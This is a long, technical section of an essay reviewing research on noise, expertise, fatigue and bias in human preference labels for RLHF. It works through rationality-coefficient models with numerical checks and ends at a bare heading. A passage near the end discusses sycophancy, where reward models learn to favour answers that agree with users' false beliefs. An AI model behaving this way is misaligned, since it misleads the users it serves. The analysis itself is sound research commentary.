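Other researchers keep β constant and add a chance that the person's answer flips, with the chance depending on the question. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, take this approach in training language models, and Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to simulated robots. If the flip probability for a pair is N, and the person would otherwise choose the better option with probability P, the observed probability is

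P × (1 − N) + (1 − P) × N.

Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer 10% of questions at random, which is equivalent to a constant flip probability N of 5%. For any single question, a flip probability below one half has the same effect as a lower β. Flipping and a lower β differ in how accuracy changes with the reward gap. With β = 1 and N = 20%, people are right 73% of the time at a gap of 2 and 80% at a gap of 6, and no gap can raise their accuracy above 80%. Without flipping, matching these results would take a β of 0.49 at the smaller gap and 0.23 at the larger one. Flipping therefore suits errors that persist even when the reward gap is large, such as overlooking a clause.

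Li and colleagues let N depend on features of the two trajectories. In one version, N rises as the trajectories become more similar, on the assumption that people struggle to tell similar trajectories apart (though similar options can also be easier to compare, because they differ in fewer respects). In another, N depends on how much force the robot's joints apply, because large variations in force can make movement look unstable. A third version flips the answers for the pairs with the smallest gap in reward, as predicted by the current reward model. They also combine these sources of noise and use language models as teachers.

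Some of these simulated teachers don't behave like a confused person. In the example formula for similarity, the flip probability N is the smaller of 1 and 1/d², where d is the distance between the trajectories. It is 25% when d is 2, but 100% when d is 1 or less. A person who can't tell two trajectories apart should be right half the time, but at those distances this teacher always picks the worse one. The version based on small gaps also flips every selected answer. As printed, the formula for joint forces depends on which trajectory comes first. A difference of 1 gives a flip probability of 67% in one order and 33% in the other, although Li and colleagues assume that the order makes no difference.

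They trained simulated robots on three walking and running tasks and several manipulation tasks. A scripted teacher compared trajectories by their true reward, and the researchers then corrupted 10% to 40% of its answers. They mainly tested whether RIME, a method that detects and filters out wrong answers, handles errors that depend on features as well as it handles errors spread evenly over all questions.

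In some settings, feature-dependent noise made RIME perform much worse, and methods without an explicit filter outperformed it in most settings. Errors can defeat a filter when they are concentrated on one kind of question. If 10% of all answers are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, correct answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one for every kind of question. If the same errors all fall on the 15% of questions that share some feature, two thirds of the answers to those questions are wrong. A filter that keeps the majority answer would then keep the mistakes and remove the correct answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback* criticises existing filters for often assuming that noise is the same everywhere, which doesn't suit preferences about language.

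Feature-dependent noise can be easier to handle than uniform noise. In the Walker task, RIME performed slightly better with noise tied to joint forces than with uniform noise when 10% of answers were wrong, and the difference grew at higher error rates.

Li and colleagues also found that language models' mistakes resembled feature-dependent noise, and they suggest that these mistakes therefore simulate those of real people. The experiments used scripted teachers and language models, not human annotators, so they don't test that comparison. They do show that two data sets with the same overall error rate can lead to very different results, depending on which answers are wrong.

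## Differences in expertise, and the effects of fatigue

A comparison that is hard for one person may be easy for another. A doctor might immediately notice a dangerous dose that a lawyer could miss. Most developers nevertheless treat all feedback as if one person had given it. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) note in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three well-known RLHF projects did so even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

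### From one coefficient to hundreds

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out three models of annotators, whom this literature often calls teachers. If person j compares two answers on topic k, the probability of choosing the better one is

P = σ(β_jk × reward gap).

The simplest model sets every β_jk to 1. A more general model gives each person one coefficient for all topics, and the most general gives each person a separate coefficient for each topic. With 20 people and five topics, the three models have 1, 20 and 100 coefficients, respectively.

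Suppose Ann, a doctor, has β = 3 on medical questions and 0.5 on legal ones, and Ben, a lawyer, has the reverse. If all reward gaps are 1 and both people see equally many questions of each kind, a model with one coefficient per person gives both of them a β of about 1.3. When they disagree about a medical answer, this model gives their answers equal weight. A model with a coefficient for each person on each topic, starting from even odds, would put the probability that Ann is right at 92%.

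*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) goes further and makes β a function of the two trajectories that the person compares. In its simulations, each teacher's β is highest for one kind of comparison and falls off smoothly for others. If a comparison mixes two specialities, every teacher's β may be low. For example, few people could judge whether a medical answer is better than a legal one, even if they know one of the two fields well.

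Researchers tested two ways of choosing among four simulated teachers on two robot tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking. Choosing a teacher at random for each question led to average final scores of 396 in balancing and 259 in walking. Choosing the teacher with the highest β for each question led to scores of 756 and 890. The improvement in walking is clear, but with only five runs and standard deviations above 330, the improvement in balancing could be due to chance.

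Daniels-Koch and Freedman also tried to avoid comparisons across specialities by choosing pairs of similar trajectories. This made little difference to walking and lowered the average balancing score to 580, possibly because similar trajectories are often uninformative. Combining similarity with a measure of the reward model's uncertainty raised the score to 794. In all these tests, the program had access to every teacher's β when choosing whom to ask. They acknowledge that this would not be feasible with real people.

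### Can a less rational teacher be more informative?

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that asking the most reliable person is often not the best rule. Suppose a learner already knows that A is better than B but not by how much. A perfectly rational teacher picks A every time, whether the reward gap is 0.1 or 10, so the answer adds nothing. A less rational teacher sometimes picks B, and how often depends on the size of the gap.

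A standard measure of how much one answer reveals about the gap is the Fisher information. After n answers, the variance of a good estimate is roughly 1/(n × information). For a Boltzmann teacher who chooses the better option with probability P, the information is

β² × P × (1 − P).

A higher β increases the first factor, but P × (1 − P) shrinks towards zero as the teacher stops making mistakes. The table shows an illustrative calculation.

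| β | Better option chosen at a gap of 1 | Information at a gap of 1 | Information at a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 4.9 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.005 | 10.5 |

At a gap of 1, the most informative teacher is right about 92% of the time, and a teacher with β = 1 is more informative than one with β = 5. At a gap of 0.2, careful teachers (those with a high β) are far more informative, because even they sometimes make mistakes when the options are this close.

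Less rational teachers have this advantage only when the learner needs to know the size of a gap. If the learner only needs to find out whether A is better by 1 or B is better by 1, a higher β is always preferable. The learner could imitate a careless teacher by flipping some of a careful teacher's answers at random, so the careless teacher's answers can't provide any extra information.

Barnett and colleagues' algorithm therefore chooses a teacher based on the learner's current estimate of the reward. For each teacher, it calculates the expected error of the learned reward after one more answer, then queries the teacher for whom that error is lowest. In their simulation, the learner had to estimate how much people care about a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan-friendliness, and could query 21 teachers with known values of β between 0 and 4. The algorithm learned the reward more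 accurately than always querying the teacher with the highest β or choosing teachers at random. It tended to query highly rational teachers first, to learn which restaurants were better, and less rational ones later, to learn how much better those restaurants were.

However, even the "less rational" teachers in this simulation were very reliable. The three weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so reward gaps between random restaurants had a standard deviation of about 30. At a gap of 30, a teacher with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, picks the better restaurant 99.8% of the time. The simulation therefore shows that choices by someone who never errs give little information about the size of a gap, but not that a developer should look for careless annotators.

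Liu, Shi and Sun similarly prove that, in their model with topics, the teacher with the highest β is not necessarily the most informative. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on lawyers and judges to compare legal answers, since people from other fields can provide valuable insights. But the theorem doesn't involve such insights, because everyone in the model has the same reward function and non-lawyers are useful only because they make mistakes at a known rate.

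A learner that can choose its questions also has less need for such mistakes. In a linear reward model, a teacher with β = 2 who compares two answers provides exactly as much information about the weights as a teacher with β = 1 who compares answers that differ by twice as much in every feature. The learner can therefore ask the more rational teacher about closer pairs, if enough are available.

Their simulations suggest that choosing good questions matters more than choosing good teachers. With 20 teachers, five topics and 1,000 comparisons, the average error in the learned weights was 3.30 when the learner picked teachers and questions at random, 2.16 when it selected only the teachers, 1.48 when it selected only the questions, and 1.25 when it selected both. But even the lowest of these errors, as printed, is no smaller than the error from estimating every weight as zero.

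Daniels-Koch and Freedman found that always asking the teacher with the highest β worked well. This is consistent with the discussion above, because they compared that rule with random selection, which often picked a teacher who knew almost nothing about the question. Their reward model also gave every answer the same weight, so it couldn't use a teacher's known error rate.

The Hidden Utility Bandit, a framework by Freedman and colleagues, adds a cost for asking teachers. At each step, a system decides whether to act on what it has learned or ask a particular teacher. In one example, the system recommends research conferences to a student and can consult three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. A system that could choose which professor to ask learned the student's interests more accurately and earned more reward than one that had to ask a random professor.

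Freedman and colleagues say that the professor with β = 0.01 will sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50, because the noisy professor's mistakes show how much better one type of paper is than another. In this example the benefit is tiny. If one type is better by 3, the noisy professor prefers it 50.7% of the time. A thousand answers, one for each step in a run, would measure that difference with a standard error of about 6. The system's advantage probably came from avoiding the two professors whose answers were nearly random.

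### Estimating rewards and coefficients together

All these methods require each teacher's β. Freedman and colleagues suggest estimating it by asking every teacher about the same pair of options. The reward gap is then the same for everyone, so the ratio of two teachers' log-odds equals the ratio of their βs.

In simulations with two teachers whose true coefficients were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061. Freedman and colleagues call these estimates accurate, but they had rescaled them so that the larger one was always 1, so nearly all the error must have been in the smaller one. A typical error of at least 0.25 is large for a true value of 0.01. The method can distinguish a fairly careful teacher from one who is guessing, but it doesn't measure precisely how close to guessing a teacher is.

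Joint estimation uses all the comparisons instead of a single pair. *Relatively Rational* describes an algorithm that learns the rewards together with the ratios between people's coefficients. It needs no calibration data, but it assumes that everyone has the same reward function.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It adjusts the rewards to fit the choices better while the coefficients stay fixed, then adjusts the coefficients while the rewards stay fixed. Each step has a single best region that is easy to find, but the combined problem may have several separate ones. Their guarantee that the algorithm reaches the true values therefore requires it to start near those values.

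The amount of data limits how finely a researcher can divide people and topics. Liu, Shi and Sun used PRISM, a data set of scores that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to language models' answers. They turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the people into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and fitted a coefficient for each combination of group and topic. Each coefficient had about 110 training comparisons on average. If they had fitted one for each combination of person and topic, each would have had about one comparison on average.

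Even 110 comparisons give only a rough estimate of β. If every reward gap were known to be 1 and the true β were 1, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.4. In practice, the gaps are also unknown.

Liu, Shi and Sun also set the coefficient for the first topic to 1 in all 14 groups. Fixing the unit of reward requires only one such constraint for the whole data set. The other 13 amount to assuming that all groups are equally reliable on that topic. If they aren't, this can distort the estimates for other topics as well.

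They then used these coefficients to choose 5,000 comparisons for training a reward model, and had the model pick the best of two to four answers to each question. People had given the chosen answers an average score of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 when the training comparisons were random. When the learner chose comparisons in batches of 100 instead of 50, the average was 69.8, compared with 69.3 for random comparisons. These experiments compare ways of selecting data, so they don't show how much a model with separate coefficients for topics improves on one with a single coefficient per person.

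### Differences between real annotators

Liu, Lu and Sun also analysed PRISM, but they made β depend on the annotator's characteristics, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Compared with a baseline group, being aged 35 to 44 added 0.19 and being aged 55 to 64 added 0.28. Being somewhat familiar with language models added 0.20, while being unsure whether one had used them directly subtracted 0.08. Fluent English added only 0.01. All these effects were statistically significant, and Liu, Lu and Sun interpreted them as differences in how reliably people judge.

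The significance warrants caution. The calculation treats all comparisons as independent, but each person contributed about 28 on average. The comparisons also come from scores, so four scored answers produce six comparisons. These six can't contradict each other, because someone who scored A above B and B above C has automatically scored A above C. Both facts make the data look more informative than they are. And because the model assigns coefficients to characteristics, it gives a careful and a careless annotator with the same profile the same β.

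Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated differences between individual PRISM annotators instead. The method takes an existing reward model and learns how each person converts its output r into a score:

score = slope × r + offset + error.

The offset captures how generous someone is in general, and the slope describes how strongly their scores respond to the reward model. With only a few scores per person, both estimates would be unreliable, so the method moves them towards the average of all annotators. The weight on a person's own estimate is

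τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of true values between people and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. If the two variances are equal, the average slope is 1 and someone's own estimate is 3, the method uses 2.

Fitting a personal conversion for each of 1,394 annotators, instead of one conversion for everyone, reduced the typical error in predicting a held-out score by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning who generally gives high or low scores. This has no bearing on β, because an offset cancels out when the same person compares two answers.

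The slopes are closer to β but not the same. If one person's scores rise by 10 points per unit of reward with typical errors of 5 points, and another's rise by 20 with errors of 10, the second person has twice the slope, but both pick the better of two answers equally often. This is because accuracy in a comparison depends on the slope divided by the size of the errors. Raj's model uses the same error variance for everyone, so it can't separate a narrow use of the scale from careless judgement.

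The two PRISM analyses also differ on whether an annotator's background matters. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political views or fluency in English explained the personal slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only gender's effect on the offset remained, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Liu, Lu and Sun found that age and several other characteristics had significant effects on β. The two analyses measure different quantities, but Raj's test also treats each person, rather than each comparison, as one data point, which makes small differences less likely to appear significant. Raj's results suggest that knowing an annotator's background is a poor substitute for having data from that annotator.

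### Poor judgement or different tastes?

The methods that estimate β in this way assume that everyone has the same reward function. If people's reward functions differ, a low β may reflect different preferences rather than poor judgment.

Suppose an annotator is very consistent, with β = 4 and reward gaps of 1, but on some topics has the opposite preference to the majority. If the learner estimates this person's reliability from the majority's rewards, it gets the following results.

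| Topics on which the annotator disagrees | Choices that match the majority's preference | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 89% | 2.0 |
| 25% | 74% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 26% | −1.1 |

An annotator who disagrees with the majority on half the topics gets the same estimated coefficient as someone who tosses a coin, and one who disagrees on more than half gets a negative estimate. Liu, Lu and Sun's model allows negative values, which they interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. If the learner uses a negative value, it treats each of that person's choices as evidence for the option they rejected, so a minority's choices add weight to the majority's preferences.

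Joint estimation can make this worse than using one coefficient for everyone. Suppose 60 annotators prefer short answers and 40 prefer long ones, all with a β of 4 and a reward gap of 1. A model with a single coefficient learns a slight preference for short answers, which are chosen about 60% of the time. A joint model whose coefficients can't be negative fits the data better by giving the 40 people a β of 0 and learning only from the other 60. In the fitted model, reliable people choose short answers 98% of the time.

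Freedman and colleagues warn that reliability estimates could correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, so that a system asks some groups less often and misses their perspectives. They recommend checking the estimates for demographic bias. The PRISM results lend this warning some support. If older annotators get a higher β because their tastes are closer to the average, giving their answers more weight makes the reward model less representative without making it more accurate.

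Separate coefficients for each topic help somewhat. If a person has a β of 4 on some topics and −4 on others, their answers can't be random, because a careless person's β would be close to zero on every topic. But a model hides this pattern if it requires β to be at least zero or averages over a group whose members disagree.

Based on a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6, Raj attributes differences in slope between PRISM annotators mainly to different values, not to noise in the ratings. A high ratio suggests that the slopes differ reliably between people, but it is weaker evidence that values are the reason, since someone who is always careless or always avoids extreme scores could also have a reliably low slope.

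A more direct test is to ask the same person the same question again. If someone chooses an option with probability P each time, independently, the probability of giving the same answer twice is

P² + (1 − P)².

The consistent dissenter in the example repeats their answer 96% of the time and a coin-tosser does so 50% of the time, even though both agree with the majority on half of all questions. Twenty repeated questions are usually enough to tell them apart, because the coin-tosser has about a 0.1% chance of repeating their answer on 17 or more of them.

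Moderate differences are harder to detect. Someone with β = 1 and gaps of 1 repeats their answer 61% of the time, and it takes almost 90 repeated questions for that rate to be two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. Developers could pool repeats from many people to estimate the average noise in a data set, even without enough repeats to measure each person.

The test works only if the two answers are independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, so the researcher should leave some time between the two questions and change the order of the options. Changing the order also exposes people who always choose the option on the left.

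Consistency doesn't prove good judgement, however. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer, or who firmly believes a false medical claim, would pass the test. A researcher can compare answers to factual questions with verified ones, but questions of taste have no such standard, and someone who consistently disagrees with the majority may have different preferences.

### Practice and fatigue

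Using a separate coefficient for each person and topic still assumes that a person's reliability on a topic stays the same all day. People may improve as they learn the task and get worse as they become tired or bored.

Suppose an annotator has β = 2 in the morning and β = 0.5 in the evening. A single β fitted to all the answers lies between the two, so it gives the morning answers too little weight and the evening answers too much. If one morning answer favours A and three evening answers to the same question favour B, a learner with a constant β leans towards B because it weights all four answers equally. A learner that uses both coefficients should lean towards A, because the morning answer counts four times as much as each evening one.

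The order of the questions matters too. If the annotator judges emails in the morning and legal memos in the evening, a constant β makes the memos look closer in quality than they are. Randomizing the order spreads the noise from fatigue evenly over both.

Economists have looked for such changes in surveys that ask people to make a series of choices. The bus commuters who ranked nine services became less consistent as they worked down the list, but this may be because the last options were harder to rank, not because people were tired. Bradley and Daly (1994) also found that the scale fell over a series of separate choices, and they attributed this to fatigue.

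Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and Fatigue During Choice Experiments*, compared people who answered repeated questions about internet services by post with people who answered them online. The postal respondents' consistency did not change over the survey, but the quality of the online respondents' answers declined. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not Bored Yet*, found no clear downward trend in scale in any of the several surveys they examined. They argue that concerns about fatigue are probably overstated and point out that Bradley and Daly's result came from a single data set.

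A flat trend is still consistent with fatigue, since practice could raise β while fatigue lowers it. These surveys are also much shorter than a working day. Someone who answers a dozen questions about internet services without losing concentration may still judge the three-hundredth chatbot answer less carefully than the first.

The studies of AI feedback in this section don't measure the effects of fatigue. Barnett and colleagues assume that each teacher's β is constant. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let it vary with the question but not with time, and the two studies that fit β to PRISM use one value per group and topic or one per profile. The closest evidence comes from Raj, who used each annotator's earlier scores to predict their later ones. Personal conversions still reduced the error by 7.6%, compared with 8.6% when the scores were split randomly into training and test sets. How generously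 people score therefore seems fairly stable over the period that PRISM covers. But we can learn little from this about whether their judgements became noisier, because most of the gain comes from the offsets.

Developers could measure fatigue by asking some questions twice in the first hour of a session and others twice in the last hour. If people's two answers match less often in the last hour, their β has probably fallen. For factual judgements, developers could also measure fatigue with questions that have verified answers, spread at random over the session.

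Response times could help explain such a decline. In the drift-diffusion model, bored annotators who settle for less evidence answer faster, while tired annotators who find the difference harder to see answer more slowly, even if both lose the same amount of accuracy. Asking bored annotators to slow down would help, while a break might work better for tired ones.

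## Systematic errors read as noise

Fatigue and lack of expertise make people less reliable, but other errors push many people towards the same wrong answer. Suppose answer A is correct but sounds hesitant, and answer B is wrong but sounds confident. If annotators are merely noisy, with β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1, each picks A 62% of the time. The majority then favours A in 69% of samples of ten annotators and 99% of samples of a hundred, so more data helps. But if B's confident tone sways annotators so much that each picks A only 40% of the time, more data makes the majority more likely to be wrong. It favours B in 63% of samples of ten and 97% of samples of a hundred.

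With two options, no positive β can correct a bias that leads most annotators to choose the worse one. Suppose A is better, but 600 of 1,000 annotators choose B, and the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that A is better by 1 or that B is. The log-odds in favour of B are 200β, so even a β of 0.01 gives B an 88% chance of being better, and ten times as many annotators with the same split would make it practically certain. With a β of zero, the learner ignores every answer, and a negative β reverses the sound answers along with the biased ones. If the reward can take any size, lowering β increases the error, with the learned gap in favour of B rising from 0.41 at β = 1 to 4.1 at β = 0.1.

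A simple model of the bias adds a second term to the Boltzmann formula:

log-odds of choosing A = β × reward gap + b.

In the example, b is about −0.9. The coefficient rescales the first term but does not change the second. A learner that knew b could subtract it, but it cannot infer b from choices alone, because annotators who really valued a confident tone would make the same choices.

### Evidence of bias in human feedback

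A confident tone affects how many factual errors people report. *Human feedback is not gold standard* used hidden instructions to make language models write more or less assertively, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with the researchers' own careful checks. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Random mistakes would blur this difference but wouldn't reverse it. The researchers admit that their checks, which covered 300 examples for each type of error, were not strictly unbiased.

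A bias is easy to mistake for noise. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's comparisons contradicted the task's reward 60% of the time in one data set and 55% in another, both from a task with a simulated hand and a pen. The paper describes these labels as exceptionally noisy, but people with any positive β should contradict the reward less than half the time, apart from sampling error. If the excess is not due to chance, the annotators were probably judging by something other than the task's reward, such as how natural the movement looked.

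Training can amplify a small bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer emotionally validating answers. In one of their examples, stress affects 20% of the labels and makes a validating answer 15 percentage points more likely to win. A validating answer that would have won half its comparisons then wins 53%, which gives it a learned reward advantage of 0.12. If developers train a language model on this reward with a penalty weight τ of 0.1, the odds of the validating answer rise by a factor of 3.3, so a 50% chance becomes 77%.

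This shift occurs even if the annotators' errors are independent. If annotators also share working conditions, their errors may be correlated, which makes their data less informative. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured such a shift in RLHF annotators.

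There is more evidence about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that a bias towards agreement enters the learned reward even with unlimited data. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward favours answers that agree with the user on average exactly when their average log-odds of beating answers that correct the user are positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. For example, if they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 2% in the tenth, their average log-odds are slightly negative.

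They also used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, for each of many prompts. For about 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As the number of candidate answers grew, the highest-scoring one agreed with the mistake more often on those prompts and less often on the others. This confirms that a biased reward leads to sycophancy, but it does not show how much of the bias came from annotators and how much from the way the reward models generalised.

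Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. Unlike a lower β, the penalty targets the unwanted preference and leaves other comparisons alone. But it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the developer must first know about the bias, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* shows can be hard.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that in 2,500 of the training comparisons it examined, the stylistic features it treats as biases were more common in the answers people chose than in those they rejected. A developer can't tell from this pattern alone whether the style swayed people or accompanied better content.

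Some systematic errors do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in people's graded preferences barely changed a reward model's benchmark accuracy, and random label noise did more damage. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports the opposite for simulated annotators whose ratings were up to two points too high or too low. The results may differ because the second experiment tested how well a model predicted the ratings themselves, so a constant offset counted as an error even though it would cancel out in a comparison. A bias distorts a ranking when it favours one kind of answer over another.

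### Short-sighted, peak-focused and optimistic people

A fitted β can still limit the damage from a bias, as Ghosal and colleagues found when they simulated three kinds of biased people in their coloured grid:

- Short-sighted people give too little weight to later rewards.
- Peak-focused people care about the most intense moment of a path and neglect the rest.
- Optimistic people overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Each outcome's probability is multiplied by exp(ω × its value) and then rescaled. With ω = 1, someone treats a 20% chance of an outcome worth 3 more than the alternative as an 83% chance.

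The simulated people followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1 but applied it to these distorted values. Ghosal and colleagues compared a learner that assumed β = 1, one that fitted β to calibration feedback, and one that knew the exact bias. With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted and peak-focused people but made no real difference for optimistic ones. For people who were both short-sighted and peak-focused, normalised regret was 0.37 when the learner assumed β = 1, 0.11 when it fitted β, and 0.05 when it knew the exact bias. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the last two are not clearly different.

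Suppose someone ignores all delayed rewards and otherwise chooses with β = 1. In three quarters of the calibration questions, the better option has an immediate reward higher by 1, so they choose it 73% of the time. In the remaining quarter, an immediate reward of 1 competes with a delayed reward of 2, and they choose the better option only 27% of the time. Their overall accuracy is about 62%, which gives a fitted β of 0.47, so the learner gives every answer about half the weight it would at β = 1. Fitting β helps by making the learner less confident in its mistakes about delayed rewards, but the learner still interprets those answers in the wrong direction and gives too little weight to the sound ones.

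To find out when fitting fails, Ghosal and colleagues checked whether the best β stayed the same across reward functions. It did for short-sighted people but varied more for optimistic ones, so a β calibrated on one reward was less useful for another. They also measured how closely Boltzmann behaviour under each candidate reward matched the biased behaviour. Fitting failed when all the candidates matched about equally well, because the learner could not identify the true reward.

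This can happen even when the Boltzmann model fits well. Many reward functions explained the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people almost perfectly, while all of them explained the behaviour of extremely optimistic people about equally badly. A researcher who only checks whether a fitted β predicts people's behaviour could therefore miss the problem.

The type of feedback also matters. Fitting β helped with comparisons made by short-sighted teachers, though over a narrower range of short-sightedness, and did not significantly improve learning from stop signals. Optimism about what will happen should not affect comparisons of two completed paths, since their outcomes are already known. If a teacher may be optimistic, a robot could therefore ask for comparisons instead of trying to find the right β for demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues caution against treating all human behaviour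 as Boltzmann choice, especially where safety is at stake.

### What a known bias can reveal

A learner that knows someone's bias can sometimes learn more from them than from a perfectly rational person. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan give the example of a driver merging into traffic. A far-sighted driver merges between the same two cars whether they care a little or a lot about speed, so an observer can't infer that preference from the manoeuvre. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by leaving the road. This is worse driving, but an observer who knows the driver is short-sighted can infer from it how much they care about speed.

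In a driving simulation, the learner had to identify one of four reward functions. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the learner's uncertainty, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none. Similar effects appeared in 20 small random environments. Every bias tested improved learning at some strength except one based on prospect theory, which describes how people weigh losses against gains. These comparisons used the best strength for each bias, and the learner knew the bias's type and strength exactly, so the results do not show that a typical biased person is more informative than a rational one.

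When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers with β = 10, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The learner mistakes this planning limit for a preference and wrongly concludes that the person can't value the distant reward much more than the nearby one.

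This looks more pessimistic than Ghosal and colleagues' results, but the two studies used different coefficients. A fixed β of 10 makes a learner very confident in its misreadings, while a fitted β would often be lower. Some of the harm in the driving and random environments may therefore come from overconfidence, which fitting β could reduce. But fitting β could not recover the extra information in the biased behaviour, because that requires a model of the bias.

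A model of a person's bias can help even when it is inexact. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness also helped, such as gradual discounting when the person actually planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. These people were all simulated, and real people may have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described yet.

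### A coefficient for each label

Horter and colleagues try to reduce the influence of biased answers without modelling how each bias works. They ask a language model, the judge, to estimate the probability D that the answer a person chose reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient for that label is

β = logistic(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the threshold at which β equals one half and k sets how sharply it falls. In their main experiment, k is 30 and θ is 0.40, so β is 0.95 at D = 0.3 but only 0.05 at D = 0.5.

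That experiment used CogBias, a large collection of questions designed to reveal 29 cognitive biases, each with a sound answer and a biased one. Horter and colleagues constructed four labels for each question instead of collecting them from annotators. Three labels favoured the biased answer and one favoured the sound answer. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

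| Training | Sound answers on CogBias |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4% |
| Fixed β | about 1.7% |
| β set for each label | 67.6% |

The fixed values, which ranged from 0.1 to 1, all failed, as did random values. This is expected, because no positive constant can overturn a three-to-one majority. On a second set of only 205 questions, the method reached 49.2%, against 9–10% for fixed coefficients, but its advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

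The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that poor judging did not make performance worse, but the average with a fixed β was already below 2%, so it could hardly have fallen further.

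They also added random errors to the judge's scores and recalculated the coefficients. Even when the judge was right only 57% of the time, the average benefit from a correctly judged pair exceeded the average damage from a misjudged one. But they did not retrain the models with these scores, and the added errors had no consistent direction. A judge swayed by confident or flattering answers would be a harder test, for the same reason that biased annotators are harder to handle than noisy ones.

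### Is it still a rationality coefficient?

In the Boltzmann model, β describes how someone chooses, so it must have a value before they choose. But Horter and colleagues' β depends on which answer the person picked. Suppose it is 0.95 if they pick the sound answer and 0.05 if they pick the biased one, and the sound answer is better by 1. The formula then gives the sound answer a probability of 72% and the biased one 49%, which add up to 121%. If the biased answer is better by 1, the total is 79%. The probabilities of two options must add up to 100%, so this β can't describe how someone chooses between them. It is better understood as a weight on evidence.

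The judge's weighting can decide the result by itself. If people choose each answer equally often, an ordinary Boltzmann learner infers that the two are equally good, but with the coefficients above it infers that the sound answer is better by about 3.7. Because the formula is steep, small differences in the judge's scores also have a large effect. If D is 0.55 for the biased answer and 0.45 for the sound one, the coefficients are about 0.01 and 0.18, so one sound label outweighs three biased ones.

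Horter and colleagues' tests support this reading. On the smaller data set, they tried a coefficient that depended on the question but not on the chosen answer, like the estimates of question difficulty discussed earlier. With it, 9.4% of answers were sound, no better than with a fixed β, compared with 54.6% for a coefficient based on the chosen answer. A question-level β can be part of a genuine choice model, but it reduces the weight of both sides equally, so it doesn't change which side has the majority. Since most of the constructed labels were wrong, it would also be useful to train a reward model on the judge's preferences alone, to see whether the human labels added anything.

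A low β also differs from an ordinary low weight. Horter and colleagues put β inside the logistic function, so the loss for one label is

−log σ(β × learned gap in favour of the chosen answer).

The alternative is to leave the logistic function unchanged and multiply the whole loss by a small weight. Both versions have the same effect on training when the learned gap is near zero. Their effects differ more as the gap grows, because a low β implies that the person would notice only a large difference. Suppose the judge can't tell two answers apart and gives both D = 0.5, so every label has β = 0.047. If three quarters of the labels favour the biased answer, the best-fitting gap is about 23 in its favour. With the weight outside the logistic, the best-fitting gap is 1.1, however small the weight is. Limited training and other examples may keep the gap from reaching 23, but a developer who only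 wants suspicious labels to count for less should put the weight outside.

### The paternalism objection

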